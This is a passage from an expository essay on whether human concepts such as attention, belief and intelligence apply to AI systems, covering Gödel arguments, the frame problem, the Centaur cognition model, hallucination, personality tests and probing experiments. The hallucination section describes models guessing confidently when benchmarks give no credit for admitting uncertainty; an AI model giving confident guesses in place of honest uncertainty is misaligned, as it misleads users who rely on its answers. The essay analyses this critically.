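Putnam had already found the flaw in 1960. The mathematician can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that as well. To prove G itself, she would have to prove that F is consistent, and since F is supposed to describe her own mathematical abilities, that means proving her own consistency. Gödel's second theorem says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, and nobody has shown that people can prove theirs. Good mathematicians have wrongly believed that their systems were consistent. Gottlob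 Frege spent years building a logical system for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell told him in 1902 that the system contained a contradiction.

Lucas replied that people give up a contradiction when they notice it, while an inconsistent system proves everything. But a program can withdraw its earlier statements too. Penrose tried to avoid the problem by assuming that the mathematician knows her methods are sound, meaning that they never lead to a false conclusion. Chalmers answered in 1995 that this assumption produces a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine.

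The philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that people have similar blind spots. Everyone else can see that the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, but Lucas would contradict himself if he said so. It doesn't follow that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. The argument still supports a conclusion that Paul Benacerraf drew in 1967, that if a person is a machine of this sort, she cannot prove both which machine she is and that it is consistent. A psychologist might still discover by experiment that F describes her.

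### Finding what is relevant

The frame problem is a more serious obstacle because it arises in everyday thought. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original version in 1969. A program that uses logic to reason about moving a cup must also be able to conclude that the cup stays the same color, that the table stays where it is, and so on for everything else it knows about. Researchers later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

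Jerry Fodor thought that this left a deeper problem, which he discussed in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* and later work: how a person finds, among everything she knows, the few facts relevant to what she is doing. Dennett illustrated the difficulty in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room, next to a time bomb. The first robot pulls the wagon out of the room to save the battery. It knows that the bomb is on the wagon, but doesn't infer that the bomb will come too. A second robot is built to work out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still working through irrelevant ones, such as whether pulling the wagon will change the color of the walls. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, does nothing because it is busy identifying thousands of them to ignore.

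A computer could easily check facts one at a time, but a fact's relevance depends on other facts. The fact that today is Tuesday is irrelevant to making leek soup, unless the only shop that sells leeks is closed on Tuesdays. Someone who knows a million facts has about 500 billion pairs to consider, and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ groups of three. Fodor held that a computation responds only to the form of the symbols it is processing, whereas relevance depends on everything the thinker knows. Although he had done as much as anyone to defend the view that thinking is computation, he concluded that computation probably explains only the mind's more specialized work, such as recognizing the grammar of a sentence, and not how people decide what to believe.

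Language models have weakened this argument considerably. Given a description of the wagon, a model can predict that the bomb will come out with the battery without first considering the color of the walls. Its learned knowledge is spread over its weights, and it computes each token by drawing on many of them at once rather than by searching a list of facts. Attention also lets every earlier token in the conversation affect how the model processes the current one. Fodor was thinking of programs that examine a few sentence-like symbols at a time, and his argument would need further work to apply to language models.

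Models still sometimes miss relevant information. In 2024, some failed the altered surgeon riddle even though it stated that the boy's mother was dead. A model's weights also normally stay fixed while people use it. If a user mentions that a bridge has closed, the model can take this into account for the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't revise anything it learned in training that depended on the bridge being open. Deciding which old beliefs to change was part of Fodor's problem. People don't solve it perfectly either. A woman can lock herself out even though she knows her keys are on the kitchen table.

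Language models show that a computational system can often find what is relevant, but they don't show how people do it. Nobody can yet fully explain how the models do it.

### A microprocessor in place of a brain

Many neuroscientists hope to find the brain's computations by recording more neurons and mapping more connections. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this approach on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and an Atari game console used a nearly identical version. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to a similar description.

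Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of a microprocessor and a simulation that gave the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, far more than anyone has for a brain. They treated the first ten seconds of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviors". The games ran without player input because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick.

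In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn to see whether the games would still start. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped only one game for 186. A researcher who found cells like these 186 in an animal might conclude that they were specialized for one behavior. But these transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, and only one game happened to need each of them.

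Other methods gave equally tempting results.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| sorting transistors by their connections | several "types" | there is only one physical type |
| comparing each transistor's activity with the screen | some respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | the examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| averaging the activity in each region | rhythms much like those in brain recordings | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
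| testing which regions' activity predicts activity elsewhere | in Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator (where results of arithmetic go) on the other registers (small stores for numbers) | the accumulator does influence them |
| reducing all the activity to six patterns | some patterns match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | both are real, but neither explains how the chip processes an instruction |

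Jonas and Kording were perhaps too dismissive of the last result, since a clock that keeps the other parts in step is an important feature of the chip. But they could recognize the clock only because they could compare the patterns with a list of 25 known signals, which neuroscientists don't have for the brain.

Since the chip does compute, failing to find a computation in a brain with these methods is poor evidence that the brain doesn't perform one. The more common mistake is to attribute a computation to part of the brain on poor evidence. Neuroscientists may conclude that a neuron computes a quantity because its activity rises and falls with that quantity, or that a region performs a task because damage to the region abolishes the ability. Both kinds of evidence were misleading for the chip.

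Jonas and Kording acknowledged that brains differ from processors in many ways, and that their games were imprecise tests because each one used many of the chip's functions at once. Disabling transistors would have told them more if they had made the chip repeat the same sum. They added that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them. The dopamine researchers knew what to look for because they had a formula that specified what the signal should be at the light, at the juice, and when no juice came. They could test it with tasks designed to separate those moments.

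### A model of 160 experiments

Researchers can also try to predict what people do without starting from a theory of how they do it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this on an unusually large scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. In a typical session, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and the transcript records which button they pressed and what they won.

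They then trained a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices in these transcripts, and called the result Centaur. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the total. Only errors in predicting the participants' responses affected the training, so the model was not trained to reproduce the instructions.

To test Centaur, its developers held back the data from a tenth of the participants. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. The developers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

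| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| new participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| a familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to what the person did, compared with 57 percent for the specialized models. Centaur outperformed them in every experiment but one. Part of this lead may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. They gave each specialized model one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur received everything a participant had done so far and could adjust to that person's habits. In the test with three slot machines, the specialized model also used parameters fitted to a task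 with two machines.

Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur through experiments on its own, feeding its choices back to it. In one task, a player chooses between two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other planet, and on arrival the player trades with an alien for treasure. A player who finds treasure after one of these rare detours will choose the same spaceship again if she learns by simple habit, but if she plans, she will choose the other spaceship, because it usually flies to the planet where she found the treasure. Some people act from habit, some plan, and some do a mixture of both, and Centaur's simulated players showed a similar range.

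In another test, Centaur predicted 64 percent of people's responses in economic games but only 35 percent of the responses of an artificial player with similar statistics. Human participants had also found the artificial player hard to predict. Centaur's training included no brain scans, but its internal states predicted the brain activity of people playing the spaceship game with a different story better than Llama's did. The microprocessor study suggests that this last result is weak evidence, because two systems can have correlated activity without performing the same computation.

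### Where Centaur differs from people

Binz and colleagues claimed that Centaur can predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment that can be described in ordinary language. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues objected in a 2025 paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, that nobody had tested the model severely and that it lacks the most basic limits of the human mind.

Their simplest test measured short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits. Centaur could recall up to 256, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news article reprinted by the website Kritik Bakis. A lecture by Peters (2025), *Large-scale models*, summarizes a later version of the paper, in which Centaur remembered lists of up to 64 items perfectly and either kept or lost each list as a whole. People usually forget part of a list or remember the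 right digits in the wrong order.

This difference comes from how the model works. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur's context window, the stretch of text it can take into account, has no limit comparable to the three or four items people can hold in mind when they can't group or rehearse them. Items in the window also don't fade or interfere with one another. Centaur predicted people's answers in the memory experiments it was trained on, so it had learned the errors people tend to make with lists of a certain length without having the kind of memory that causes them. When the lists got longer, it had no examples to follow.

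Bowers also reported that Centaur could be induced to give a response time of one millisecond. People can't react nearly that fast even when an experimenter tells them to, and a good simulation of a participant would reflect that. This is weaker evidence about how Centaur works than the memory test, because the response time is a prediction in Centaur's text output, not a measurement of how long it took to respond.

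Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether the model uses the instructions at all. On the four tasks where it did best, they deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the sequence of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks with the instructions deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when it saw only the choices. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat her last choice, and does not really understand the instructions.

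The third condition is the most revealing, though it supports the narrower conclusion that Centaur predicted the recorded behavior well but failed as a substitute for a person in a new situation. The people in the data had never received the order to answer "J", so Centaur predicted their choices better by ignoring it. But a real participant who received that order would press J, and a simulated one should do the same. This failure matters because Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting anyone. Musslick (2025) compares what a reliable simulated participant could do for psychology to what AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has done for chemistry.

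The first two conditions are less damaging. A transcript without instructions may still show that the player would have won 50 points by planting a tree, and a human reader could work out the task from that. People's tendency to repeat their choices is also a real, if shallow, fact about them. Centaur did significantly better on every task with its original input. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made this point to Live Science in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, and noted that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks, but he thought they had shifted the burden of proof to Centaur's defenders. Live Science asked the Centaur team about the findings but received no reply before publication.

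### Prediction and explanation

Bowers's more fundamental objection is that even if Centaur predicted human behavior perfectly, it would explain nothing about human thought. He compares it to a digital clock that agrees with an analog one. Either clock can be used to predict what the other will show, but studying the digital clock won't reveal how the analog clock's gears work. Bowers had made a similar complaint about neural network models of vision, whose supporters, in his view, emphasize successful predictions and play down failures.

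*Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step toward a unified model of behavior "*sans* cognition". It argues mainly that a theory of the mind has to rule things out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or allows a memory to become steadily easier to recall as time passes. The drift-diffusion model likewise rules out people answering faster when they wait for more evidence. But Centaur's method could fit data from people who did any of these things, or data unrelated to people. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial player, which Binz and colleagues might cite in its defense, reflects what this particular model learned from human data. With different training data, the same method would have produced a model that predicted the artificial player.

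Binz partly agrees. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and that he hopes it will serve as a benchmark for theories. Psychologists can use its predictions to see how much of people's behavior is predictable, and therefore how much a good theory still has to account for.

Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy. In its description, people choose the product with more positive ratings, and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. As a formal model, this rule fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked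 at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

Suppose that only the best expert likes product A, while the two least reliable experts like product B. Counting the ratings gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, so the tie-breaking rule predicts that people will choose B. A second strategy gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from best to worst. A then scores 1 and B 0.375, so this strategy favors A. Binz and colleagues replaced the tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. With equal weights, A scores 1 and B about 1.19, so the new model predicts that people will be almost evenly divided. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the tie-breaking rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new model 71.7. Unlike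 Centaur, the new model is simple enough for a psychologist to read.

This is a useful answer to the claim that prediction contributes nothing to explanation, since the researchers used Centaur to find where their first theory was wrong. But the new model is still a hypothesis about how people choose. Someone who always combined the two strategies might make much the same choices as someone who switched between them from one pair of products to the next. To tell them apart, a psychologist could record which ratings each person looks at. Counting requires looking at all eight, but a person following the best expert can stop once she sees that this expert likes only one of the products.

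## Human words and human tests applied to machines

Psychologists can check a model such as Centaur against human behavior, but engineers who name part of a machine after a human ability usually don't check whether it matches what people do. The word can then lose most of its meaning while people keep drawing the old conclusions from it. *Attention* is a good example because psychology and engineering both define it precisely enough to compare.

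### Attention in a transformer and in a person

Ashish Vaswani and his colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017, in a paper called "Attention Is All You Need". The operation in the title updates each token with information from other tokens. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the tokens' keys to determine how much of each value to use:

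Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose the tokens are "Ann", "hurt" and "herself", and the network is updating "herself", whose query is (1, 1, 1, 1). Each token's score is the sum of the products of matching entries in the query and that token's key. Here d is 4, so the network divides the scores by 2.

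| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

The result is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (5, 5), or about (7.9, 2.1). Most of it comes from Ann's value, so an engineer would say that "herself" attends to "Ann". A large model repeats this calculation in many parallel units, called heads, in each of its layers.

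Floridi and Nobre explain that in psychology, attention covers the processes that prioritize signals relevant to guiding behavior in the current situation. People need such processes because their capacity is limited. In 1953 Colin Cherry played a different message into each ear and asked listeners to repeat one. They could say almost nothing about the content of the other. Signals also compete. When two objects appear in the part of the visual field that a neuron covers, the neuron responds mainly to the one the animal is attending to. Attention also takes effort, and Daniel Kahneman built a theory around this in 1973, drawing on evidence that people's pupils widen as a mental task gets harder.

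Competition carries over to the transformer because the weights must add up to 1, so a token can gain influence only if others lose it. If the key for "hurt" matched the query as well as Ann's does, Ann's weight would fall from 0.67 to 0.42. Sensitivity to context also carries over, since the weights depend on which token the network is updating.

The network's attention is not limited in the same way as human attention. The network computes separate weights for each token it updates, so giving "Ann" a large weight in one calculation does not reduce the weight available in the others. A word with almost no weight in one head is still available to the other heads and to later layers, whereas Cherry's listeners had lost the second message. Effort has no counterpart in the network, which does the same number of calculations whether the weights are spread evenly or concentrated on one word.

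Competition is central to theories of attention in the brain, so Floridi and Nobre go too far in calling the similarities "superficial and negligible". But the everyday conclusions people draw from the word depend mostly on features that machine attention lacks. Someone who hears that a model "paid attention" to one word may infer that it based its answer on that word and neglected the rest. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this inference on networks that classified texts, and found that they could often substitute very different attention weights with little change in the output. Other researchers disputed how far the result extends, but it shows that a large weight on a word is not enough to establish that the model based its answer on that word.

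### Three names for false output

Names can also suggest the wrong cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The usual name for this error, *hallucination*, suggests a fault in perception, though nothing indicates that the model misread the question. Some researchers prefer *confabulation*, a term from neurology for when some patients with damaged memories describe in detail things that never happened and believe what they say. The word suggests that the speaker fills a gap in memory without meaning to deceive.

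In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue for a third name, "bullshit", in the sense used by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. For Frankfurt, a liar has a view about the truth and tries to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. They argue that language models are indifferent to truth in this way because their designers built them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact.

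Frankfurt wrote, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter always tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. A system without intentions cannot try to deceive anyone, and a blog post, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, objects that the concept does not fit something that is not an agent. Hicks and colleagues can answer with their distinction between "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead, and "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They claim that the models clearly produce at least the soft kind. But indifference alone doesn't explain why a system makes errors, since a pocket calculator is equally indifferent to truth and its answers are almost always right.

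Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation in two parts. One concerns the original training on text. Imagine a mixture of true and false statements about birthdays, half of each, that a system has to sort. A language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting errors) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

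where δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and is usually small after this stage of training. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the middle term is about 0.003. A model that sorts 10 percent of the statements wrongly will therefore produce false birthdays about 20 percent of the time or more.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer a birthday it has never read. Statisticians can estimate how many facts are missing from a sample by counting the facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

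Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this, which is the other part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns zero, a model that is 60 percent sure of an answer earns 0.6 points on average by guessing. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

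They propose announcing a confidence threshold, t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake loses 9 points. The model that is 60 percent sure would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points by guessing, so it should abstain, while a model that is 95 percent sure would average 0.5 points and should answer.

*Confabulation* fits the first part of this explanation quite well, since the model has no record of the fact and produces a plausible substitute. It fits the second part less well, because a confabulating patient does not notice the gap, while *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. *Bullshit* is misleading about the scoring, which does depend on truth, because only a right answer earns the point. But the scoring treats a falsehood and an admission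 of ignorance alike. *Guessing*, the word Kalai and colleagues use in comparing models to students in an exam, describes the cause better than any of the three names. It also suggests an experiment, since a model trained under the new scoring should abstain more often. Their 2025 paper argues for the change but does not report training a model that way.

Researchers who use the same term may disagree about what counts as an instance of it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. These claims are compatible because the proof counts any output that doesn't match the correct answer as a hallucination, including an abstention, while OpenAI counts only confident falsehoods.

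### Words with two meanings

Computer scientists have known for fifty years that such names can mislead. In a 1976 paper, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a program does. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and he is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. He also thought that GPS, an early program whose initials stood for "General Problem Solver", should have been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

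Replacing a mental word with a technical term does not always count against the mental word. If we call attention "weighted averaging", tokens still compete in the formula, and only the suggestion of effort disappears.

McDermott was mainly concerned with researchers who fool themselves. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) consider what happens when investors, journalists and the public encounter the words. They argue that many AI terms have a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one, so speakers can benefit from the everyday meaning and retreat to the technical one if challenged. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", from *glossary* and *gaslight*.

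One of their examples is *agent*. Google describes AI agents as systems that pursue goals and show "reasoning, planning, and memory". A developer challenged on the word can say that an agent is just a program that generates text, runs other software and stores the results in a loop until it meets a stopping condition. *Alignment* similarly suggests harmony with human values, but in practice may mean a good score from a model of people's preferences. LaCroix and colleagues make the same complaint about *reasoning* and *introspection*. They do not claim that every speaker intends to deceive. An exciting name can spread even if everyone who uses it is sincere, because it helps papers get noticed and products sell.

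Their argument shows that speakers can exploit the two meanings, but not that the everyday one is false. Concluding that an agent has no goals because it is a loop would repeat the "just an X" fallacy. LaCroix and colleagues also rely on examples and do not measure what readers infer from the words. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models are widespread and becoming more common. That finding does not show how the terms affect readers. People might credit chatbots with minds whatever words we use for them, because chatbots write fluently. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

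Critics' words can have the same fault. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) notes that "bullshit generators" first referred to Frankfurt's technical sense of "bullshit" and then became a general account of what the models are. The phrase is a much stronger insult than the definition of soft bullshit supports.

A defender of AI vocabulary can point out that sciences often borrow words and refine them. In physics, a porter who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no *work* on it, yet people don't consider this use of the word deceptive. LaCroix and colleagues accept that *agent* has a legitimate technical history in several fields. The defense succeeds when people learn the new definition together with the word, as physics students do. It is weaker for *hallucination* and *agent*, because most people who see these words in headlines never see a definition.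 Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can reform such language by decree, but they expect technical meanings to adjust as knowledge improves. If so, speakers can help most in the meantime by saying which of the conclusions people usually draw from a word they would defend. For example, a company that sells an agent that "plans" should be able to say whether the agent will change course when a step fails.

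### What a personality questionnaire measures

Human psychological tests label their results with human words. If a researcher gives a language model a personality questionnaire, the scoring sheet will produce a number for "extraversion" whether or not the model has any such trait. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot is dead.

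A questionnaire is indirect evidence. Psychologists usually assume that each answer depends on a hidden trait:

answer = α + λ × trait + noise

Here α is the answer's usual level, and λ, the loading, is how strongly the trait affects it. Psychologists estimate the loadings from how many people's answers vary together. If a question has a different loading in another group, the same answer no longer indicates the same amount of the trait. Psychologists therefore check for measurement invariance, meaning that respondents with equal amounts of the trait are equally likely to give each answer, whatever group they belong to. Translated questionnaires can fail this check even when all the respondents are people.

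A model can get human-looking scores on a personality questionnaire by accident. These questionnaires include reversed questions, so agreeing with "is outgoing" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "tends to be quiet" lowers it. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both, scoring turns the second 4 into a 2, and the average is 3. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five main traits were between 2.89 and 3.66, so a model that gave the same answer to every question would seem to have an ordinary personality.

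Sühr and colleagues tested for invariance by giving a 60-question inventory to a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. They gave it the inventory 100 times, with some randomness in the answers, and compared the loadings with those from 470 people. They had to leave out 18 questions because the model's answers to them never varied. The table shows the loadings for the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness.

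| Trait | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for. Open-mindedness accounts for 36 percent of the variation in people's answers but only about 6 percent in the model's, and neuroticism accounts for about the same share of the model's.

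This is good evidence against comparing the two sets of scores, but weaker evidence that the model has no stable traits. The human loadings describe differences between 470 people, while the model's describe random variation in one system. If one woman filled in the questionnaire 100 times, her answers might not show the usual five traits either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. They report that the loadings also failed to match when researchers created more variety, for example by telling the model to answer as different characters. The result may not hold for newer models.

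Questionnaire scores should also predict other behavior. For example, a person who scores high on extraversion should talk more at parties. According to Sühr and colleagues, Jung and co-workers reported in 2026 that models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality did not predict their behavior in related tasks. This is a more serious problem than unequal loadings, because predicting behavior is the main reason for measuring a trait.

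### Right and wrong answers for other reasons

Questions on ability tests have correct answers, but what a correct answer shows depends on how people normally reach it. François Chollet pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers who know the form of an intelligence test can solve it themselves and write the solution into a program. The score then reflects the developers' intelligence. A language model's developers don't write its answers, but its training data may include the test questions or very similar ones.

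The best-known comparison of people and language models on theory of mind shows that a test score can make a model look better or worse than it is. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people in terms of what they believe and want. In 2024 James Strachan and his colleagues gave a set of theory-of-mind tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, running each model 15 times, and compared the results with those of 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse than people at recognizing a faux pas, while Llama 2 outperformed them.

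In one faux pas story, a woman tells her friend, who has just bought new curtains, that the curtains are horrible. The test asks whether the speaker knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 often answered that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly. It had failed the original question because it avoided committing to an answer. Llama 2 had succeeded only because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, even when the researchers changed the story to make that less likely. The original test had therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order. Both models are now old, but a newer model's perfect score would need the same follow-up.

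Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new tests for traits on which AI systems differ. They still accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, worry about the opposite mistake of concluding that a model lacks an ability because it failed a human test.

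One source of this mistake is an extra demand unrelated to the ability being tested. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or compare the probabilities it gives to the two. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often do better with the second method, because the first also requires them to make explicit judgments about sentences. Testing people and models under unequal conditions can have a similar effect. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

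Another source is what Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method different from the human one does not count. If a network learns a general procedure for addition that no person uses, it can still add. Memorizing a list of sums would not be enough, because the network would fail on new ones.

These warnings are compatible with most of what Sühr and colleagues say. Both papers deny that a score on a human test can be interpreted on its own, and both recommend experiments on what produces it. They differ over where to begin. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers must start from human abilities and treat them as a guide to what to look for, not as a requirement. That seems right for abilities we can define by success at a task. "Has" agrees with "every child" no matter who is speaking, so a test of grammar can apply to a model once the researcher has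 removed the extra demands. But a questionnaire about open-mindedness has no correct answers, and psychologists identified the trait from differences between people. The scores have no established meaning for a model until someone shows that they predict what the model does.

Blaming a model's failure on a test's "extra demands" requires separate evidence, because otherwise the explanation could excuse any failure. For example, some models did much worse at continuing patterns of letters when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and his colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly. Experimenters can test this reply by printing each letter's position beside the letter and checking whether the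 models still fail, which would show that counting was not the problem.

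## Belief, reasoning and self-knowledge in language models

Researchers cannot learn from a test score how a model arrived at its answers, but they can look inside the network. They can record every number it computes, change some of them, and run the same prompt again from exactly the same starting point. Nobody can do this with a person. Such experiments are one way to check whether *believe*, *reason* and *know oneself* apply to language models in anything like their ordinary sense.

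### Reading out a state and altering it

Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to explain how researchers test whether an internal state represents something. A model that has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" should give a higher probability to "are" than to "is", because the subject is "keys". It may do this by keeping track of whether the subject is singular or plural, or it may use some shortcut. Researchers can find out in three steps:

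1. They collect the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes in a given layer, for many sentences. They then train a small separate program, called a probe, to tell singular subjects from plural ones using only the activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry the information.
2. They alter the activations to remove or reverse this information and leave the rest alone. If the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, it was using the information.
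3. They look at the model's mistakes. Suppose it continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe reads the activation as plural, and shifting it toward singular corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it had represented the subject as plural.

Researchers can alter one piece of information in an activation while leaving others intact. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the probe showed that the first is larger when the subject is plural and the second is larger when it is singular. For "The keys to the cabinet", the activation is (3, 1), and researchers change it to (1, 3). The difference goes from 2 to −2, but the sum is still 4, so any information encoded in the sum is unaffected. If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", it was using the difference to choose the verb.

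The second step matters because a network can carry information it never uses. In 2022 Karim Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and its verbs agreed with their subjects less often. All three steps together still rely on a theory of what the state is for. Without one, a critic could say that the state tracks the nearest noun and so was right about "cabinets", just as the frog's state might stand for "fly or bee".

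Researchers also have to check that a state does not represent something broader than they think. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. It reached its strongest values only for that bridge, which suggests that it did not represent bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the direction represents the bridge, but not that the model believed it was a bridge, since the researchers had only strengthened a concept, and a concept by itself is neither true nor false.

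A network trained on the board game Othello had states that come closer to belief. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes could identify from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When researchers altered the activations for one square, the network's next move changed to fit the altered board. It therefore had a state that represented "this square is black", guided its moves and could be wrong. Later studies suggested that it works out the board using many separate rules that sometimes conflict.

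### Four conditions for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask whether a language model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark in producing its text. They propose four conditions that such a mark should meet, at least to some degree, before we call it a belief.

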